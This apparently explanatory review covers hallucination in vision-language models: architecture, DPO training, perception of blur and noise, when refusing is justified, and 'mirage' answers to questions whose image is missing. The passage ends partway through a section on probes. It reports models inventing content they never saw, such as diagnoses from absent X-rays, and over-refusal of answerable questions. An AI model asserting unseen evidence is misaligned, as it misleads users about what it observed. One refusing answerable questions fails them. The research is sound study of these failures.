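# Hallucination in vision-language models: low-level perception, self-awareness and targeted instruction data

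## How vision-language models answer questions about images

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about an image in text. Papers also call it a large vision-language model (LVLM) or a multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and ask about medical scans. The answers are fluent even when they are wrong, and they often describe things the image does not show, which researchers call hallucinations. Many of these errors involve objects, such as a bench that is not there, but a model may also misdescribe how the picture looks, for example by calling a blurred photograph sharp.

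The remedies researchers have tried for hallucination include fine-tuning a model on examples built from its own mistakes and training it to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise be wrong. The second remedy may teach a model to recognise its failures, or may only make it refuse more often. Telling these apart requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer and what "not knowing" can mean for it.

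### From photograph to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a red flower in front of a hedge and asks, "Is the flower in focus?" The camera focused on the hedge, so the right answer is no.

The image encoder processes the photograph first. In the usual procedure, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), it cuts the image into square patches, of 16 by 16 pixels for example, and converts each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, then adjusts each vector using all the others, so that the vector for a patch of petal also contains information about its surroundings. The output is large. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model on which some of the work on low-level perception builds, encodes a small version of the whole picture and several more detailed crops. In the experiments of *Why MLLMs Struggle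 to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), this came to four views, each encoded as 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers.

A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens (words or fragments of words), and it has its own vector for each token in its vocabulary. A connector translates from one kind of vector to the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the model LLaVA, used about the simplest connector possible, a single matrix $W$ that multiplies the encoder's output $Z_v$:

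$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The resulting vectors $H_v$ have the same length as word vectors and are called visual tokens. A newer connector, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), is a small two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token. The information that distinguishes a crisp petal edge from a soft one must be preserved through this step too.

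From here on the image has no special status. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens simply take their places in the language model's input, next to the tokens of the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. For an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

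$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the image, the question and the answer so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. For the flower, the answer depends largely on whether the first token is "Yes" or "No". Every later token is conditioned on that choice, so after a "Yes" the model may well go on to describe finely detailed petals. The procedure never compares the finished sentence with the photograph. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model produces it only if training has made it probable for this image and this question.

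Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Hallucination in Large Visual Language Models*, point out that an error can enter at any of these points, and often at more than one. The encoder may drop the relevant detail, the connector may translate it badly, or the language model may fall back on what is usually true of photographs of flowers. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Words*, attribute much of the problem to the encoder. They argue that the common encoders, because they learned to match images with captions, keep the meaning of a scene but discard texture and fine structure. This explanation favors their own model, which has no separate encoder, but developers of encoder-based models have worked on the same weakness. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its encoder and feeds them into the first three layers of the language model to preserve low-level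 as well as high-level information.

Models without a separate encoder pass lightly processed image patches straight into one network. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists several that have narrowed the gap with the leading three-part models. The three-part design is still common. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), even Qwen3.5, trained on mixed text, images and video, has a vision encoder whose output enters the stream of text tokens.

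### Three kinds of training

Developers usually start with two parts that are already trained, a language model that predicts the next token of text and an encoder that matches pictures to captions. They then pre-train the combined model to align the two. Liu and colleagues froze both parts and trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 images with captions. Qwen3-VL's developers also began by training only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, but then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. After this stage, a model can relate pictures to words but is not yet good at following a user's request.

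Instruction tuning trains a vision-language model to answer questions about images. Developers fine-tune the model on instruction data, which are example questions about images paired with target answers, and adjust its parameters to make each token of the target answer more probable. The question's tokens do not count towards the loss (the quantity that training reduces). To obtain such data cheaply, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates of photographs from COCO, a public image collection, but not the photographs themselves. GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples from these: conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that call for reasoning. In the paper's printed example, the captions mention people, luggage and a black vehicle in an underground car park, but not whether the photograph is sharp or well exposed. A text-only model can hardly write sound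 questions about blur from such material.

The conversation data in the same recipe also gave the model no practice in declining to answer, because Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers. *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by a different Liu, finds that refusals are rare in instruction data generally. It links this, and the shortage of examples whose right answer is "no", to many models' tendency to answer "yes" to whatever a user asks. Instruction data can also be targeted, meaning built from one particular model's errors.

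Preference optimisation usually comes last, and it works with comparisons. For one image and one question, the training data contain a preferred answer and a rejected one. The older way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best solution to that training problem has a known mathematical form, and by rearranging it one can write the reward $r$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in terms of the model's own probabilities:

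$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term involves a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Put into a standard formula for the probability that one option beats another (the Bradley-Terry model), the difference gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

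$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \right], \quad \text{where } \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Term by term, with the flower as the example:

- $x$ is the prompt, here the photograph and the question. $y_w$ is the preferred answer ("No, the flower is soft") and $y_l$ the rejected one ("Yes, it is sharp").
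- $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. Their ratio $\rho$ therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer, not how probable the answer is outright.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the frozen copy. With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further from the copy to achieve the same reduction in loss.
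- $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the preferred answer wins. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of "No, the flower is soft" and halves that of "Yes, it is sharp". With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. They found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

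The formula contains only pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and people decide what goes into them. It has no term for whether an answer is true or whether the model could have got it right. "I don't know" can be the preferred answer when the alternative is wrong, or the rejected answer when the alternative is right. A dataset with many pairs of the first kind and few of the second may well make the model more likely to refuse in general, including on questions it would have answered correctly.

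### Hallucination and low-level perception

A hallucination is an answer that asserts something the image does not support. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an inconsistency between what the image contains and what the model writes. The two definitions differ on claims that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. In an example from Liu's dissertation, a model captions a photograph of a man walking down a street with "He is heading to work". Under the first definition, this is a hallucination because the image does not support it, though annotators may disagree about such cases. The dissertation excludes them and considers only errors about objects that can be checked against the image.

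Low-level perception means judging how an image looks, including its blur, noise, exposure, colour, lighting and composition. Recognising objects means judging what the image contains. A model can name the objects in a photo correctly and still be wrong about the focus. *Q-Bench+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of low-level perception, sorts its questions by whether they concern distortions, which make a picture technically worse, or other attributes such as colour and composition. It also sorts them by whether they concern the whole picture or part of it. One of its examples of a question about part of a picture is whether a red flower is in focus. A model must find the flower before it can judge its sharpness, so low-level perception and object recognition are not fully independent.

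Low-level questions are also harder to mark than questions about whether an object is present. Zhang and colleagues observe that one person may call a photograph's clarity average and another call it poor without either being mistaken. They added pairs of images partly for this reason, because people who disagree about a single picture tend to agree on which of two is clearer. When a model calls a slightly soft photograph "fairly sharp", it is hard to tell a hallucination from a difference of opinion, and a benchmark's answer key makes the distinction look clearer than it is in the picture.

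### Self-awareness and the reasons for not knowing

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *MM-SAP*, introduced the term self-awareness to image perception, using it to mean a model's ability to recognise which information it can and cannot perceive from an image. In their tests, a self-aware model answers when it would be right and refuses when it would be wrong. The term does not imply consciousness, and refusal here means declining because the model does not know the answer, not for safety reasons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs*, extended this idea to questions about properties such as clarity and lighting.

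A refusal is justified if the model would have answered the question incorrectly, and is over-refusal if it would have answered correctly. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would also have no self-awareness in this sense. Experimenters therefore need to find out what the model would have answered, typically by asking again without the option to refuse, and they use these answers in their scores.

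A model may fail to answer a question about an image correctly because it lacks evidence, ability or knowledge. If a user asks for a car's number plate and the plate is outside the frame, the evidence is missing, and no model could read it from that photograph. If the plate is in plain view but the model misreads it, the model lacks the ability to use evidence that a person or a better model could use. A model lacks knowledge when, for example, it correctly identifies a bridge but has no information about who built it. An encyclopaedia would help in that case, but a sharper picture would not.

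A model that is supposed to notice its own limits has to detect missing evidence and missing ability in different ways. Sometimes the question alone shows that the evidence is missing. Wang and colleagues, for example, include questions about sounds and smells, which a model could learn to refuse without looking at the picture. The wording of a question doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to answer it. "Is the flower in focus?" is answerable, so only something about how the model processes this particular image could indicate that its answer will be wrong. The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. A model that can't read a blurred license plate lacks evidence if nobody could read it and lacks ability if a person could, but its output may look the same either way.

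The experiments in this literature test different ones of the three, so a result on one need not hold for another. MM-SAP has 400 questions that go beyond the image, 350 that need outside visual knowledge, and 400 about basic visual matters such as colour. For the basic questions, Wang and colleagues assume that every model has the information it needs, so they never count a refusal as justified. That assumption leaves out missing ability, and it looks doubtful on their own figures, since the best model they tested answered only 75% of the basic questions correctly. The low-level questions of Sun and colleagues do cover missing ability, because a person can normally see the answer in the image. Both groups tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. It refused 77% of the MM-SAP questions that went beyond the image. On the low-level questions about single images, it got about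 a third wrong and gave a justified refusal to fewer than one in a hundred.

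## Errors in seeing blur, noise, lighting and other low-level features

When a vision-language model describes an out-of-focus flower as sharp, information about the blur may have been lost before it reached the language model, or the language model may have received it and still answered wrongly. Training the language model can help only in the second case, because it cannot restore information lost earlier.

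### Where the information can disappear

Resizing can cause the first loss of detail, because many models shrink each image to a fixed size before encoding it. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 60 times as many pixels as a 448 by 448 square, so each pixel in the small copy is an average of about 60 original ones. Averaging removes most of the random speckle called noise, and a blur five pixels wide becomes narrower than a single pixel. The copy can therefore look clean and sharp even though the original does not. *LLaVA-Assessor* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a model for judging picture quality that takes still images at their original resolution, because quality depends on pixel-level detail.

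Shrinking an image can also help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that people find by zooming out. The models missed it at full resolution, where background detail dominated, but found it in reduced copies. However, this hidden content is a large-scale pattern, while noise and slight blur exist only at the smallest scale, so a resolution that helps models detect one will probably make the other harder to detect.

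Image encoders trained on captions often retain information about low-level features, although they are usually suspected of losing it and a caption reads the same whether the photograph is sharp or soft. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 encoders without changing them. It trained a linear classifier, which can only weight and add up an encoder's output numbers, to predict how much JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing an image had undergone. Accuracy could exceed 80% with caption-matching encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which many vision-language models use. Guessing would give 17% for the six levels of compression and 33% for sharpening or resizing.

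*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that encoders pick up traces of the camera because these help them guess the caption. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. To strengthen such links, the researchers gave each category of image its own level of JPEG compression. Encoders trained on these images became more sensitive to compression and also to other traces, such as resizing and the make of the camera. Training on blurred, recoloured and greyscale copies made encoders less sensitive, because a degraded copy keeps the same label as the original. DINOv2 was trained on such copies and is among the least sensitive encoders.

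So whether an encoder discards information about image quality depends on its training, and the encoders in common use keep a good deal of it. But these experiments did not test noise or motion blur directly. Some of the traces are also too faint for people to see, and an encoder that retains a trace of sharpening does not necessarily represent how sharp the picture looks to a person.

Evidence is mixed on whether the connector loses visual information. *Finer* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on LLaVA-1.5's image features were substantially less accurate with features from after the connector than with those from before it, on six tasks that depend on fine visual attributes. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar features, before and after the connector, and finds that the rankings diverge by 40 to 60%. This is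 weak evidence of loss, because a reversible change, such as stretching the features in one direction, can alter which images are nearest without removing information. The paper's second test provides stronger evidence. It reconstructs the encoder's features from the connector's output, patch by patch, and poor reconstruction helps to explain wrong answers to questions about fine detail.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, locate the main failure later, in the language model. They gave the same visual tasks to an encoder on its own and to a full model built on that encoder. One task, which they call low-level matching, is to find a point marked in one picture among four candidates in a second picture of the same scene, taken in different light or from a different angle. With the DINOv2 encoder alone, picking the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to that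 of the marked point was right 82% of the time. The full model, which had to answer a written question with A, B, C or D, was right 17% of the time. With a blank image in place of the pictures, it scored 25%, the same as guessing.

Fu and colleagues applied the same direct reading to the visual tokens after the connector and inside the language model. It still worked, with some decline in the last layer, so the information had not been lost. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, with equal numbers of trainable parameters and 5,000 examples per task. Fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gain on most tasks.

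Matching points is very different from judging blur, whatever the task is called. Another of their tasks, choosing which of two artworks resembles a third in style, is closer. Texture statistics from CLIP's features gave the right answer 76% of the time, while the full model was right 54% of the time and chance is 50%. These models are now old, but Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, describe a similar underuse of visual evidence in several model families, including Qwen and Gemma. They improved accuracy without any training by masking the image to highlight the regions that the deeper layers attend to.

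### Naming the distortion

A model can detect a defect and still misname it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigate the Low-Level Visual Perception in Vision-Language Based Image Quality Assessment*, tested this by asking models which distortion an image had. They combined four public collections of artificially distorted photographs and sorted the distortions into seven types: blur, noise, brightness, compression, contrast, colourfulness and jitter. Undistorted images formed an eighth class, "clean". They used 14,306 images for training and 3,576 for testing.

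Li and colleagues compared mPLUG-Owl2, a general vision-language model, with Q-Instruct, a model of the same design that other researchers had trained to describe image quality. mPLUG-Owl2 named the right class 14.92% of the time and called nearly everything blur. Q-Instruct was right 9.05% of the time and mostly answered "blur" or "jitter". Guessing among eight equally common classes would give 12.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that Q-Instruct had overfitted to the phrasing of its training examples. Part of its low score may instead be because it had learned to describe pictures freely, while the test required one particular label.

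Li and colleagues then fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl2 on the training images, each time adjusting only some of its parts.

| Part fine-tuned | Correct distortion type |
|---|---|
| None | 14.92% |
| Connector | 72.12% |
| Language model | 74.24% |
| Connector and language model | 74.15% |
| Encoder | 83.43% |
| Encoder and connector | 88.80% |
| Encoder and part of the language model | 91.45% |

The model still reached 72 to 74% with the encoder frozen, so the encoder's original output must have contained enough information to identify most of the distortions, even after the researchers resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and the model compressed it into 64 visual tokens. This information was available to the model before fine-tuning, but it still answered "blur".

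Fine-tuning the encoder helped more, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder matters most. It does not follow that the original encoder was at fault. An encoder that trains on the answers can learn to do the classification itself and pass on features that already resemble the word "noise". Their measure of the distance between image features and distortion words fits this reading. It is the relative change in cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

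$$\text{Similarity change} = \frac{\cos(V, L) - \cos(V^{\text{init}}, L)}{|\cos(V^{\text{init}}, L)|}$$

$V$ stands for the visual tokens after fine-tuning, $V^{\text{init}}$ for the same tokens before it, and $L$ for the vector of the correct distortion word. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the similarity by 181%, and fine-tuning the connector by 87%. These are relative increases, so even a rise from 0.02 to 0.056 would count as 180%. A second measure is the change in the score that the model's output layer gives to the correct word. Fine-tuning the connector raised this score most, by 14.5%, compared with 11% for the encoder.

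Fine-tuning the language model alone changed the similarity by only 0.42%, as expected, because the measure uses the visual tokens before the language model has processed them. Accuracy still rose from 15% to 74%, so moving the features closer to the words is evidently not the only way to get the right name.

All the distortions in this experiment were artificial, and the training and test images came from the same collections, so the 91% probably overstates how well the model would recognise camera shake in an ordinary photograph.

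Fu and colleagues got the largest improvement from fine-tuning the language model, while Li and colleagues got it from fine-tuning the encoder. The difference may well come from the tasks. To match marked points, a model has to find several places in two pictures and relate them to the letters in the question, which the language model does. Identifying one distortion for a whole picture needs no such comparison, so the encoder can do it alone. In both experiments, the model already had much of the information it failed to use.

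### What current models still get wrong

Newer models see better, but perception is still their most common failure on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people can answer, 316 of them with images. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, based on labels assigned by a model. Labels from a second model put the share at 72%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

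These figures are only indirect evidence about blur. Kelly and colleagues found that the most common errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). None of their 20 categories concerns blur, noise or exposure. The closest is colour identification, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They also kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the 73% applies to errors on questions chosen to expose weaknesses.

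The same study scored models on whether they answered four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before answering, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. On colour questions, extra reasoning raised scores by an average of 4.9 points. The models had no tools for cropping and enlarging part of a picture, so longer reasoning gave them more text to work from but no new visual tokens.

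Training on low-level features improves a model's answers about them. Jia and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision on more than a million examples about image and video quality. Its accuracy on 1,495 questions about single images rose from 74.68% to 80.79%, slightly above the 79.06% scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025. On questions about pairs of images, its accuracy rose from 52.75% to 74.33%, although each training example contained only one image or video.

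When the training data combined requests to rate quality on a fixed scale with almost identically worded requests for a description, training lowered the model's accuracy on the 1,495 questions to 72.43%. Jia and colleagues solved the problem by removing the written question from the rating examples. The model still got about one answer in five wrong, and the gains on still images levelled off early as they added data.

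### Should a model refuse to judge blur?

Low-level questions seem well suited to the answer "I don't know", because the contents of a picture seldom reveal whether, for example, it is in focus. By contrast, a model that cannot make out the sink in a photograph of a kitchen can still guess that there is one, because kitchens usually have sinks. Blur and noise also weaken the evidence for other answers, so a model that overlooks them may confidently read out an illegible number plate. People rely on judgements about these features when they decide whether to retake a photograph or which repair to apply.

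The point about context is mostly right, though content does offer some clues. Stojnić and colleagues report statistics linking subjects to lenses, apertures and exposure times, and a night scene is more likely to be noisy than a beach at noon. But these are tendencies across millions of photographs, and they are little help in judging a particular one.

A user who is told that a blurred picture is sharp may lose the chance to take another. If the model instead reports blur that isn't there, the user may try to repair the picture and damage it. In *LL-Bench* (Liu, Duan et al., 2026), experts examined photographs that models had restored. Each of the ten large generative models shifted colours, changed objects or altered the structure of the scene in at least 7.9% of cases, about twice the average rate for conventional methods. Whether the picture is blurred or sharp, the answer "I can't tell,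 please zoom in" would inconvenience the user very little.

The argument from weakened evidence is a reason to want accurate low-level perception, and it supports refusal only for the questions that depend on that perception. To refuse the question about the number plate, a model has to notice that the photograph is blurred. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked about the blur has no such warning.

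The main objection to training models to refuse questions such as "Is this blurred?" is that a person can normally see the answer. A refusal is therefore second-best at best, and developers should improve the model's visual perception. The fine-tuning results of Li and colleagues and of Jia and colleagues support this view, and Kelly and colleagues also conclude that reliability requires stronger visual perception. If the encoder already captures the blur, it seems perverse to train the language model to decline when it could learn to answer.

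The objection is even stronger for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a refusal nothing, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should then give it only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If an error loses three points, the threshold for answering is a 75% chance of being right. On a yes/no question, though, a model that can detect that its "yes" is probably wrong should answer "no" instead of refusing. The better of the two answers always has at least an even chance of being right, so refusal makes sense only when that chance, $p$, lies between 50% and the threshold. A model that made the best use of its information would therefore have answered at least half of the refused questions correctly, and at least half of its refusals would count as over-refusals even though every one was sensible. When there are more possible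 answers, such as eight distortions, none may have an even chance of being right, so most refusals could be justified.

Even with better perception, a model will sometimes need to decline to answer. Resizing can remove visible blur from a photograph, and no improvement to the encoder or the language model will recover evidence that is missing from the input. Because the smaller copy looks sharp, the model would have to consider how much the original was shrunk, then either ask for a closer crop or decline. Refusal is also an option for borderline pictures on which people disagree, and for errors that remain after training, such as the one in five that Jia and colleagues report.

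These remaining errors are hard to predict from the type of question. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three. In most of the sets that a leading model failed, it only ever got one version wrong. Current models seldom decline to answer in such cases, and only 4% of the wrong answers gave no definite reply. However, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers this way, so it is unclear from their figures whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

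## Answers given without visual evidence

A vision-language model can also answer a question about a picture without using the picture. The wording of the question often suggests an answer. For example, asking what type of fracture an X-ray shows implies that there is a fracture. If the model's guess is plausible, readers can't tell from the answer alone whether it used the image. Researchers therefore remove the image and see how the model answers.

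### Describing pictures that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 questions that refer to a picture and sent them to models with no picture attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, number plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude current in late 2025. GPT-5 also judged the responses, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

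All the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as invented details about an input that exists. If hallucination is defined more broadly, as an assertion the image does not support, a mirage is an extreme case. A mirage can still be correct, because a guess about an unseen X-ray may match the real one.

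The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The same models acknowledged the missing image more often in their chat interfaces than through their programming interfaces. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage.

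For medical images, the invented findings leaned towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, again with no image attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. These included heart attacks and melanoma, which call for urgent action. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the results show how the model responds to false information about its input. They do not show how often it would invent findings when a user forgets to attach a file.

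Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that this leaning arises because pictures tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy, so the typical picture behind a medical question shows an abnormality. An invented normal result can do harm too. In one example, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray it had never received, which could falsely reassure a patient whose upload had failed.

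### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, a model's accuracy without images was 70 to 80% of its accuracy with them. The medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images.

This ratio does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right. That is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with the images. But luck does not explain all of the result. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 61.5% of the time with the images and 44% without them, more than double the chance rate.

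Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA are inconsistent with this. The model answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points.

Most of the benchmark prompts also required the model to select exactly one answer. The scores therefore measure how well the questions can be answered from their text alone, and are poor evidence about whether a model would have pointed out the missing image if free to do so.

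Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no image encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers from the training portion of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. They removed all the images. On the held-out test questions, the model ranked first, ahead of the leading vision-language models, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Training on questions of the same kind gave it an advantage, and it could not read an actual X-ray. A model can therefore reach the top of this benchmark using only regularities in the questions and answer options.

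To repair three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 23 to 26% of the questions remained. Many of the discarded questions were probably sound, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right by luck on 49% of the questions.

With the images restored, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, below the 20% expected from guessing. By construction, these were questions it had answered wrongly without the image. A score below chance would be expected if the model often repeated its wrong answers when given the images, although the questions may simply have been hard.

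### Deceived, or going along with the question?

A model that describes a missing X-ray might be processing the question as if an image were present, or it might detect that there is no image and still produce the kind of answer the question calls for. In the second case, the model already has the information it needs to decline, and training only has to make it act on that information.

Asadi and colleagues tried to separate the two with GPT-5.1. They gave it benchmark questions without images, as before, then repeated them with an instruction saying that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the instruction was added. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, it was lower with the instruction in 23 categories, higher in five and unchanged in two. They infer that there are two modes of operation. A model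 told to guess reasons cautiously from the text, while a model that behaves as though it has an image also draws on hidden patterns in the questions.

The fall in accuracy is a useful warning to people who build benchmarks, because they often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess. This check evidently misses some. The fall is much weaker evidence that the model was deceived. The added instruction told the model that the image was missing and asked for a guess and a written reason, and any of these could have changed the answers. A model that was only going along with the question might also lose accuracy, because describing a typical slide may bring up associations that lead to the right option, and an instruction to guess could stop the model from producing that description. The experiment also covered only one model.

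The effect of wording on refusals is more informative. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of photographs of the same scene and asked them to count objects across both, judge whether the photographs were consistent, or decide which of two objects was closer to a third. They then removed the photographs for four open models and counted how often each model said it could not answer without them.

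| Model | Refusals, counting (of 700) | Refusals, consistency (of 300) | Refusals, spatial (of 300) | Spatial accuracy without images | Spatial accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 300 | 293 | 1.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63.7% | 85.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% | 80.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.7% | 77.0% |

Gemma refused nearly every spatial question but almost no counting questions, although it saw no images for either. The prompts may be part of the reason. All three tasks prescribed an answer format, but only the counting prompt asked for a number "and no explanation", which leaves no room for a refusal. Gemma broke the prescribed format on the other two tasks to refuse. A number is also easy to guess, since most scenes contain only a few of any object. Gemma's blind counts were right 34% of the time when both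 photographs showed the same objects. Suhas and colleagues did not swap the instructions between tasks, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

The accuracy columns show that an ordinary benchmark score heavily penalizes refusal. Without images, Gemma scored almost nothing on spatial questions because it refused to answer, while Qwen3-VL scored 63.7% by guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered "yes" to every consistency question and scored exactly 50% both with and without the photographs.

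Ahmed and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect when images were blank or unrelated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had the right image in 45% of cases, and an instruction to answer directly raised this to 90%. The instruction did not change the evidence available to the model that something was wrong.

These results favour the view that models often answer as if the question's premise were true. If a model reports that an image is missing under one wording but describes one under another, the absence must be detectable from its input, and the wording must affect whether the absence influences the answer. The evidence does not show that models know the image is missing and conceal it. Three of the four models in the table never refused in 1,300 questions, and these may have no representation of a missing image that affects their answers.

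### One failure or two?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside the models and argue that mirages have two causes. The first is "textual bias", in which the model answers from the wording and ignores visual information. The second is a "spurious image", in which the model forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers from that.

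Their experiment concerns answers that a model gives when the image is present. Nobody can see directly whether the model used the image, so they compared each answer with the one it gave after they removed the image. They labelled the original answer mirage-like if the two reached the same conclusion in similar words, and non-mirage if the model pointed out the missing image. They set aside unclear cases.

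To prevent the topic of a question from revealing the label, the researchers had another model write four paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing changed the label for some questions, so the researchers could compare a mirage-like and a non-mirage answer about the same image. This is further evidence that small changes in wording determine whether a model acknowledges a missing image.

They then trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute). Probes trained on the matched pairs and tested on all three benchmarks together were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest on VQA-RAD, at 75% and 72%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 65% and 52% of the time across the three benchmarks. The activations therefore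 seem to contain information beyond the choice of words, but the margin is modest, and on one medical benchmark it was only about one point for Ovis.

A different probe, trained on the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 97% accuracy for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. The labels also come from comparing the model's behavior with and without the image, so the probe's input contains much of the information that defines them. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden signal than it appears, although the probe could still be a practical detector if each question can be run twice.

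The probes distinguish mirage-like answers from others. They do not distinguish spurious images from textual bias, and the case for two causes rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the text of a question $Q$ helps a model to find the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

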